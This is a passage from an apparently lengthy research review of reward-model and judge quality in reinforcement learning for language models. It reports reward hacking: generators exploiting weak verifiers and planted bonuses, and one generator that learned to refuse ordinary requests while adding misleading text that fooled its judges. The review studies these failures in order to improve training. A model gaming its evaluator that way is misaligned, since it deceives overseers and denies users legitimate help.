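| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some increase might occur without exploitation, because a generator probably meets the easy criteria first, so the later credits would include more doubtful ones. But the strong verifier's rate did not rise, and results on HealthBench, an outside set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, are consistent with the panel's. The generator started at 0.214 on HealthBench. With the weak verifier, it peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong one, it reached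 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The verifiers differed much less on a separate set of fixed responses that human experts had graded. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored 80.2. The three panel judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as the strong verifier, so the panel may sometimes have been wrong when it rejected a credit from that verifier. Despite the four-point difference, the run trained with GPT-4o-mini got worse while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

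Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds:

- In 36.0%, the verifier accepted part of a compound requirement, such as a drug's name when the criterion also asked for the dose.
- In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the response had said it.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

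All three are failures to read carefully, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a reward model's comprehension matters. But the method may exaggerate the role of reading. GPT-5.4 described each error under instructions not to mention the subject matter, so mistakes caused by a lack of medical knowledge couldn't form their own category.

The researchers repeated the medical experiment with the weak verifier and generators of 14B and 32B parameters. At all three generator sizes, the panel rejected about 39% of new credits at first and about 25 percentage points more by the end. The panel judged the larger generators' answers to be better, but their share of wrong credits grew at about the same rate.

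A developer with no better judge than the training verifier can't measure wrong credit this way. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs only the generator. They give it the rubric, have it write responses, and then measure the probability it assigns to the same responses without the rubric. When this probability stopped rising, the panel's scores had usually stopped improving too.

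The same test showed that the generator could already do much better when it saw the criteria. Before any training, the panel gave the 7B model 0.75 in medicine with the criteria and 0.25 without them. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the criteria above 0.38.

### A rubric that leaves things out

A verifier that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the generator's answers before and after it was trained on medicine with the strong verifier. The panel of three models preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained generator's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

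On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric gave the trained generator 1.07 points more for completeness, but 0.85 less for factual correctness, 1.10 less for relevance and 2.91 less for conciseness. Its answers had become nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

The cause is probably the mix of criteria in the rubrics. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The generator went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria for content to 42.5%, while its score on the criteria for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

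The preference for the untrained generator may be somewhat overstated. When judging without the rubric, the models had instructions to count false claims and to favour a short, accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a narrower margin.

Using the strong verifier instead of the weak one still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even a reward model that understands the text perfectly can't penalize a fault if it is told to check only for other things.

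### The gap or the reward model's own weakness

These results bear on a central disagreement about the parity claim, which is whether harm comes from the gap in understanding between the two models or from the reward model's own weaknesses. If the gap causes the harm, developers need a better reward model each time the generator improves. If the weaknesses cause it, a good enough reward model might remain safe as the generator grows, and a flawed one would be unsafe even with a small generator.

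The cleanest way to test whether a gap in understanding between the generator and the reward model leads to exploitation is to keep the reward model fixed and vary the generator. This changes the gap but not the reward model's weaknesses. OpenAI and Mahmoud and colleagues both found that larger generators did not exploit the same reward model more, which is evidence against the gap as a cause.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a third comparison in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 generators of three sizes on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold evaluator. The table gives average percentages from late in training on a separate set of questions.

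| Generator | Gold score, medicine | Training judge's excess, medicine | Gold score, science | Training judge's excess, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 48.1 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| 8B | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |

The training judge overrated the smallest generator the most. In medicine it gave all three generators nearly the same score, between 66 and 70, although their true quality differed widely. This may be partly because a small generator meets fewer criteria, which leaves more for the judge to credit wrongly. The fall in the gold score from its peak had no clear relationship with generator size and was largest for the 4B generator in both subjects.

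The same study shows that harm also depends on how developers use a judge. With the same judge, the 8B generator's gold score in science rose from 50.4 to 57.4 when Yang and colleagues left out a random half of each rubric's criteria at every step. As a result, no single shortcut could raise the generator's reward every time.

A small generator can also exploit a much larger judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a 27B judge and added a bonus whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tried four features on each of two datasets, and the generator exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases.

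The generator took between 68 and 478 steps to find the bonus. It found the bonus early when the feature was about as common in good responses as in poor ones, and late when good responses rarely had it. A feature that was hard for the 4B model to produce on request also spread more slowly once training began to favour it. The experiment shows that being nearly seven times larger than the generator doesn't protect a judge once it has a flaw. It can't show how many flaws a 27B judge would have by itself, because Wang and colleagues planted the ones they tested.

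This evidence suggests that the reward model's own weaknesses matter more than the gap in understanding between it and the generator. Wang's comparison of 12 pairings on grade-school mathematics also supports this. The main exception is Raychev and colleagues' short-story experiment, where larger generators peaked sooner against the same 4B reasoning judge.

The generator's ability probably still matters, however, because it has opposing effects. A more capable generator can earn more of its reward by doing the task well, so shortcuts help it less. But it can also produce triggers that a weaker one would never find, and its mistakes are harder for verifiers to catch. These effects may roughly cancel out among the small models in these studies but not among larger ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a generator used a Qwen model, and the generators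 rarely had more than 32 billion parameters.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might fail for models that could. A generator able to infer how its reward model scores text could search for flaws that random sampling would almost never reach. The gap in understanding could then matter much more, because the generator might find a weakness that neither the reward model nor its developers had detected.

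## Whether reward models use the understanding they have

The parity claim is about a reward model's capacity to understand text, but the generator learns only from the reward model's score. Developers usually assume that a reward model with this capacity will use it when scoring. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) states the assumption openly: scoring a response takes semantic understanding, and fine-tuning a large language model into a reward model builds that understanding in. Cobbe and colleagues' suspicion that their verifiers relied on coarse heuristics was an early reason for doubt. Later experiments test the assumption by changing a text and checking whether the score changes as a careful reader's judgment would.

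### Scoring a solution without the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the scores of four open reward models for mathematics (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) moved after changes to their input. Some tests deleted the question, replaced it with a different one, or replaced its numbers with random ones. Others cut part of the reasoning.

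Of three changes to the question, deleting it generally affected a 1.5B reward model's scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question affected them more, and putting random numbers in the question affected them most, especially on grade-school problems. Cutting the second half of the solution often had a large effect, and leaving only the final answer had a larger one. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that researchers have overstated the role of understanding the problem.

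They also had the reward models choose among several solutions. The table gives the generator's average score on four mathematics tests. The Qwen reward model chose among 16 solutions from a 7B generator, and the Llama reward models chose among 8 from a 1B generator.

| What the reward model read | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B, one score per solution | Llama 8B, a score for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
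| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| A different question and the solution | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the two Llama reward models kept 71% and 77% of their gain. A solution to a word problem usually repeats the numbers and names the quantity being calculated, so a reader can reconstruct much of the question and check the arithmetic. The question is needed to catch a solution that misreads it at the start and then reasons correctly, and catching such errors may account for the rest of the gain. The Llama model that gives one score per solution also did slightly worse without the question than without half the solution.

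The results with a different question are more consistent with comprehension than with the paper's conclusion. Every candidate is then a wrong answer to the question beside it, so a reward model that understood both would score them all low and choose more or less at random. The Llama models did about as well as random choice. A 7B Qwen reward model also lost almost all of its three-point gain with the wrong question, though it lost almost none with no question. The exception was the 1.5B model, which kept about half of its two-point gain. Most of these reward models evidently use the question when they have one.

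However, the test with only the final answer suggests a real limit. A reward model that could solve the problem itself would need only the question and the answer, but these models depended on seeing the reasoning written out. This may be partly because a bare answer is unlike the text they trained on.

### Rewording that should change nothing

Rewording is a cleaner test than deleting a question, because deletion removes information and so might change even a good reader's score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to response pairs from RewardBench, all of which preserve the meaning or at least which response is better. Some were mild, such as paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back. Others were meant to mislead, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of a correct program and "# good" after every line of a wrong one.

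All ten reward models tested, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, were less accurate on the transformed text. Many fell below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and accuracy dropped by similar amounts in larger and smaller models. Of the seven models with a separate scoring layer, the one that was most accurate on the original text was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 transformations.

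A reward model can score well on RewardBench's mathematics pairs by using format as a shortcut. The right solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Its accuracy would have stayed the same if it had relied only on the mathematics and fallen close to zero if it had relied only on the format, so it seems to have used both.

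Some of the other transformations are poor tests of whether a reward model fails to use understanding it has. One shifts every letter of the prompt 13 places along the alphabet, and a reward model may fail on it because it can't read the prompt.

The same paper tests a remedy. The researchers trained a reward model on human ratings, then trained another from the same checkpoint with an extra term in the loss:

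$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of $y$ written by Llama 3 70B. The second term penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, and $\alpha$, set to 10, controls its weight. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training: original / transformed | With the paraphrase penalty: original / transformed |
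|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 / 54.1 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

In both chat categories, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy roughly in half, partly because accuracy on the original text fell. In ordinary chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 3.1 came from worse accuracy on the original text and 4.3 from better accuracy on the transformed text. In safety, accuracy fell on both, probably because the training data contained no safety examples.

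The gain on transformed text is still good evidence that ordinary training leaves some understanding unused. The two reward models had the same size, starting checkpoint and human ratings. The penalty added no new ratings and probably very little knowledge, yet it also helped with transformations unrelated to paraphrasing. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples helped less.

The more robust reward model was also more useful. When each model chose the best of 64 responses, or chose responses for fine-tuning the generator, a Llama 3 70B judge preferred the robust model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning, unlike these two methods, lets a generator search for wording that the reward model overrates. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a generator against a reward model that scores reasoning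 steps. When the researchers rephrased the generator's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

### Two scores from one language model

The way a reward model computes its score can also determine how much of its understanding the score reflects. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model with the same data and loss. An explicit reward model adds a scoring layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of the response. An implicit one has no such layer, and takes its score from how much training has raised the response's probability:

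$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ is a constant. DPO trains a reward model of this kind, whether or not anyone uses it to score text.

In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement in one of four wordings, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned this preference perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, so they nearly always preferred disagreement.

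Suppose "Yes" is a preferred response, "No" is a rejected one, and "Absolutely" never appears in training. In an explicit reward model, if only the scoring layer is learning, a training step on this pair changes the score of another response $\bar{y}$ in proportion to

$$h_{\bar{y}} \cdot (h_{\text{Yes}} - h_{\text{No}})$$

where $h$ is the internal state after reading a response. A language model that understands the words has similar internal states for "Absolutely" and "Yes", so the score of "Absolutely" rises too. An implicit reward model instead has to make the token "Yes" more probable. The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one, so this can take probability away from "Absolutely" and lower its score. The network may represent the two words as near-synonyms, but its score depends heavily on which one appears.

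Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case of this. If responses are one token long and the internal states are frozen, the implicit model's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at exactly 50%, however well those states capture meaning. In their experiments, they trained all the weights and used longer responses. The table gives average accuracy for six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

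| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

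The implicit models did worse than models with a scoring layer when the wording changed, but ten points better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. A scoring layer therefore isn't always the better choice, though the paper leaves open why the implicit models did better on mathematics and code.

In the earlier test, implicit models could recognize Hamiltonian cycles but not produce them. This counts against the rival explanation that implicit models do worse because they must also learn to generate good responses. Razin and colleagues also checked two smaller differences. An implicit score draws on the internal state at every token, and it subtracts the starting model's log-probability. They trained explicit models on the intermediate states and removed the starting model from the implicit score, and found that neither difference explained the gap.

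The last row of the table matters most for the parity claim. After training on chat, explicit models built from these six language models judged chat correctly 75% of the time. After training on mathematics, they did no better than guessing on a mixture of chat and code. They could presumably still read chat, but the mathematics training had not connected that ability to the score.

### What the score responds to

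Researchers can also look for the features of a text that a reward model's score depends on. A sparse autoencoder expresses a network's internal state as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands, many of which correspond to recognizable topics or phrases. Researchers can then remove one feature from that state and measure how much the score changes.

The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes this kind of search in a 7B preference model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. Features for repeated text, web addresses and the phrase "I don't know" lowered the score. Deleting the "I don't know" feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Features for polite exchanges and for conceding a mistake raised the score. The author confirmed several of these effects by writing new responses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised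 its score, as did telling the user "you're right" after a correct answer.

A reader of the post traced two of these features to the training data. Among pairs where only one response contained a web address, people preferred the one with the address 199 times and rejected it 940 times. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these counts alone would subtract 1.55 points for a web address and 0.33 for "I don't know". People may have rejected many of the responses for good reasons, such as that the address didn't exist, but the preference model seems to have learned to penalize web addresses in general.

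The evidence comes from only one preference model, which had a weak base model, GPT-J, and inconsistent training labels. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000, a selection that probably favoured crude features. The search also found features for grammar and staying on topic, and all the features together did not fully explain the difference in scores. The author would be very surprised to find the same faults in the preference model behind ChatGPT.

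Stronger language models seem to offer better features. *SparseRM* (2025) examined the features of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, using TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Four of the ten most relevant features concerned whether a statement was correct, including one labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks". Such labels are easy to misread, since a feature may respond to text about falsehood without detecting that a statement is false.

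Features can also mislead because a part of the network that seems to add a lot to the score may have little influence on it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares these two measures in two 8B reward models, using about 695 response pairs. It calculates how much each part appears to add to the score, then measures the part's actual effect by swapping its activity between the better and worse responses. The correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. This is less of a problem for the GPT-J results, because they come from deleting features and rewriting responses.

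### Information that doesn't reach the verdict

A more direct sign of unused understanding would be information inside a judge that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, rate solutions to mathematics and science problems for qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. When the small models were asked for ratings, they matched DeepSeek-V3's poorly. But simple classifiers trained on the small models' internal states, usually with fewer than 100 examples of each rating, predicted DeepSeek-V3's ratings much better.

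Li and colleagues propose that evaluating text takes much less capacity than generating it, and that small models fail as judges mostly because they put their evaluations into words badly. The results support the second claim better than the first, because the target was another model's opinion. That opinion may depend partly on style, and a classifier can predict such opinions from surface features. Mahdavi and colleagues' classifier did well on proofs by using surface features.

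Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, avoided that problem by using unit tests to establish which programs were correct. They asked two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, for a one-word verdict on whether a program was right. Then they searched the internal state for a small part that controls the verdict, so that copying it from one example to another also transfers the verdict. They trained a classifier on this part to estimate whether the verdict could be trusted.

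For Qwen3-Coder, the classifier ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones more often than the probability the model gave its own answer did. It was ahead by 11 percentage points on familiar programming languages and 9 on new ones, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The network therefore contained some information about the verdict's reliability that was missing from its stated confidence. The advantage did not carry over consistently to gpt-oss-20b or to a different set of problems.

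It is also unclear how useful this hidden information would be for training. Campos and colleagues' methods for predicting whether programs were correct succeeded largely by recognizing problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem, which best-of-N and GRPO require.

### Whether better training would help

Faults in the training data explain many of these failures. *RRM* (2024) notes that if 80% of the preferred responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The paper proves that ordinary preference training can't always distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for something that accompanies it. A larger reward model trained on the same pairs would face the same ambiguity.

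*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an 8B reward model that scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66. A language model of this size can probably explain the difference between the two terms, but the reward model's score barely reflected it.

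The training objective also matters, even when the data are fixed. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained reward models with 0.6B and 1.7B parameters on the same human ratings. Some learned only which responses to a prompt were better, while others also learned how good the responses to that prompt were on average. It then used the models' scores to pick the best 30% of responses across many prompts. At both sizes, the responses chosen by models that had learned the averages were about 0.1 points better on a scale from 0 to 4, although those models were slightly less accurate at ranking responses to a single prompt. Learning the averages therefore helps with selecting training data, but it would not help GRPO, which compares responses only within a prompt.

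Changing how the reward model produces its score can sometimes help. Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns fooled verifiers up to 77.9% of the time when the verifiers wrote out a verdict, while verifiers that output only a score resisted them. Another example suggests that closer supervision of the score might also help. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a 32B reward model trained to give coherent scores to unfinished responses. Among answers to a question about the capital of Italy, it scored "Rome" highest. The score for "It is Rome" dipped at the opening words and rose sharply at the correct name, and adding the false nickname "The City of Love" lowered it. The example covers only one easy question and doesn't show how an ordinary reward model of the same size would score these answers.

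The evidence on whether size alone solves the problem is mixed. On *RM-Bench*, a 340B reward model reached 69.5% accuracy, slightly below the 70.1% of an 8B one. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, leading reward models averaged 46.6%. Gupta and Joshi also report that larger judges are not reliably harder to fool with empty phrases. But NVIDIA's 72B reward model gave less weight to style than its 7B one after training on the same pairs. Larger models may therefore make better use of good data, but none of these studies both varies size with the training held fixed and measures how much a model's understanding affects the scores it gives.

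A reward model's capacity sets only an upper limit on what its score can reflect. The explicit and implicit reward models trained on mathematics were built from one checkpoint and had the same capacity, but they differed by more than 40 points when the wording changed. If a larger reward model doesn't produce a better generator, the extra understanding may have been unnecessary, or it may never have influenced the score. Measuring only the reward model's size and the generator's final quality cannot distinguish these explanations.

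## Whether reasoning, rubrics or reference answers can make up for less understanding

Developers can have a small judge reason before it scores, give it a rubric, or show it a correct answer. This help might get the judge to use understanding it already has, or it might supply understanding from a person or a stronger model. The difference matters for the parity claim because, if a small judge scores well enough only with help from a stronger source, scoring still requires the same understanding, part of which now comes from outside the judge.

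### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason with judges that answer at once. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on these scores. Some judges learned only to predict the score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, and then practised with GRPO. If the gold evaluator's score was $s$ and the judge's was $\hat{s}$, the judge earned

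$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

so missing by three points still earned 0.89. The practice mainly stopped the judges from producing malformed answers, so most of their skill probably came from the imitation.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three generators (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps. With judges that didn't reason, every generator eventually exploited its judge. Most reached the maximum reward while their gold scores fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and let gold scores peak higher, but even the 14B judge, which was larger than all three generators, did not prevent it. With that judge, the researchers also tried four strengths of a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and none prevented the fall.

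With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, to a very high level. Static tests would not have predicted this, because the 4B reasoning judge agreed slightly less with the gold evaluator than the 14B judge that didn't reason (85.9 versus 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

But the generators had not learned to write better responses. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the Llama generator trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently declined ordinary requests and added misleading text that made the refusal look correct. The gold evaluator's instructions already warned it about responses written to manipulate the score, and several stronger versions of the warning didn't help.

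The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared the generator's responses with another model's on a newer version of ArenaHard. GPT-4.1 preferred the generator's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. With that score, the 8B generator ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, even though it had mostly stopped doing what users asked. It scored only 39% on difficult technical requests. Another Llama generator, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, learned a related trick and scored 86% on those requests. The two Qwen generators trained with the 4B judge did less well on ArenaHard, so the result depends partly on the generator.

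The experiment is a success for small reasoning judges by the gold evaluator's scores, but it is a failure by any ordinary standard because a user would get a refusal. The reasoning seems to have made the judges better at reproducing the gold evaluator's verdicts, including its mistakes. The generator fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which are much more capable than it is, so a large lead in understanding again failed to protect a judge.

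### What the reasoning traces supplied

To test whether the gold evaluator's written reasoning mattered, Liu and colleagues trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges without it, using only reinforcement learning on the gold evaluator's scores. Generators exploited these judges in much the same way as they had exploited the judges that didn't reason. At 4B, the reasoning judges trained with and without the gold evaluator's reasoning had nearly the same agreement with the evaluator (85.9 and 85.1), but their generators' gold scores moved in opposite directions.

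This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Raychev and colleagues' short-story experiment, where reasoning judges trained worse generators than answer-only judges did. Those reasoning judges were also trained by reinforcement learning on the gold evaluator's choices, without seeing its reasoning. In both studies, reasoning learned in this way gave little protection. The results still differ for judges that answer at once, which did fairly well with stories and badly here. The story experiment used a different training algorithm and ran for only about 460 steps, so it may have ended before the worst of the decline.

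The amount of reasoning also mattered when Liu and colleagues trained three 8B judges on reasoning that the gold evaluator had produced at different effort settings.

| Effort setting | Average length of the judge's reasoning | Agreement with the gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Generators exploited the low-effort judge most severely. The medium-effort judge led to higher gold scores, but on average they were still lower than with the high-effort judge. Longer reasoning lets a judge analyze more before scoring, but in this experiment it also gave the judge more reasoning from a stronger model to learn from, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

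Reasoning helps a judge use some of the understanding it already has. Before any training on the gold evaluator's scores, the Qwen3 models agreed with the evaluator more when they reasoned, except for the 1.7B model, which often skipped the reasoning. But when an untrained Qwen3-4B served as the reasoning judge, it soon gave the generators much higher scores while their gold scores improved only a little. A judge trained on another model's reasoning must also be able to use it. A 1.7B judge trained on the gold evaluator's reasoning did better than one that answered without reasoning first, but its generators' gold scores still eventually declined.

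### What a rubric adds

A rubric can give a judge specific knowledge it lacks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic and who needs sodium bicarbonate. The usual formula multiplies the patient's base deficit (40), weight in kilograms (65) and 0.3, which comes to 780 milliequivalents. Correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours. One rubric criterion is that the response recommends this dose. A judge can check that by looking for the number, without knowing why 780 would be too much.

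Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics like this for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by reference answers. They then tested how much rubrics help judges of different sizes on 3,027 pairs of medical responses. Each pair contained an answer that clinicians had approved and a version that a language model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics raised accuracy for every judge, and most for the smaller ones.

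That test probably overstates how much rubrics help. It seems likely that the approved answer was also the reference for the rubric. If so, the rubric listed features of the response the judge had to pick. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less, but they were still better than none.

The researchers also trained a 7B generator with four judges. The judge gave each response a single score from 1 to 10, based either on the prompt and response alone or on those plus all the rubric's criteria. The table shows the generator's score after training, in percent.

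| Judge | With rubrics | Without rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |

Rubrics raised the 7B judge's score by 4.7 points, putting it above the 32B judge without rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics reduce the need for a large judge. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from the 7B judge. The 14B judge barely improved, GPT-4o-mini gained more than either of the larger Qwen judges, and the gap between the best and worst judges narrowed only from 3.4 points to 2.9.

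Another of their experiments is more informative about the source of the benefit. The researchers always used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and varied what it received along with the prompt and response. The scores are from 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Help given to the judge | Generator's score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by Qwen 7B | 31.9 |
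| Rubric by GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 |
| Rubric by GPT-4o | 34.2 |
| Rubric by o3-mini, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric by people | 34.8 |

When GPT-4o-mini judged with rubrics it had written itself, the generator's score was 8.8 points higher than with no help, nearly three quarters of the 12-point gain from the best rubrics. Even rubrics from a 7B model did almost as well. Writing out what a good answer to a particular question should contain seems to make a judge apply knowledge that it has but doesn't use when it simply gives a score. The criteria have to be specific to the question, since a fixed list of general ones worked less well. Outside knowledge accounts for the remaining three points or so.

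However, GPT-4o-mini apparently also graded the final test, using HealthBench's own rubrics. A generator that had learned to exploit how GPT-4o-mini credits criteria would also do well on the test, and Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of exploitation when GPT-4o-mini was the training verifier. Some of the gain from rubrics may therefore not be real. Training with rubrics also beat training with plain scores by up to 7% in relative terms on a multiple-choice science test, which is less vulnerable to this problem because the right answers are known.

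Rubrics written by experts can help a judge agree with experts nearly as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several language models decided whether responses to 101 professional tasks met each criterion in a rubric. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both averaged 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. The rubric writers had already decided what mattered in an answer, so the judges only had to check whether each response contained it.

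Some judges can't reliably apply a rubric even when they are given one. With the same medical rubrics, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 90% of criteria, while Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on 62% and wrongly accepted far more criteria as met.

Liu and colleagues tested whether rubrics stop a generator from exploiting its judge. The gold evaluator wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a 14B judge that didn't reason used the rubrics both in its own training and when it scored the generators. With rubrics, agreement with the gold evaluator rose from 41.7 to 60.9 for the untrained 14B model and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the trained judge, but the generators still exploited the trained judge.

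This is consistent with the gains Gunjal and colleagues found. Their runs lasted 300 steps, a quarter as long, and apparently had no separate gold evaluator that could reveal exploitation. A rubric helps a judge grade the kinds of response the rubric's writer anticipated. Over a long training run, a generator can produce text that nobody anticipated, and the judge then has to recognize without the rubric's help that something is wrong.

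### Questions the judge cannot answer

A reference answer is the most direct way to supply missing knowledge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests how much it helps on questions that the judge gets wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions and answers about business and finance. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts after nine months. The payments total \$21,000 over the two years, so nine months' expense is \$7,875, although the company has paid only \$3,000 so far. A judge that confuses payments with expenses will accept \$3,000 as the expense, but with the worked answer beside it, it only has to compare numbers.

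The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and experts graded the responses. Five of these models then judged pairs of responses in which one was right and the other wrong. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) on questions it had answered correctly itself and on questions it had answered incorrectly.

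| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: expert reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own reference | Could not answer: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
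| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

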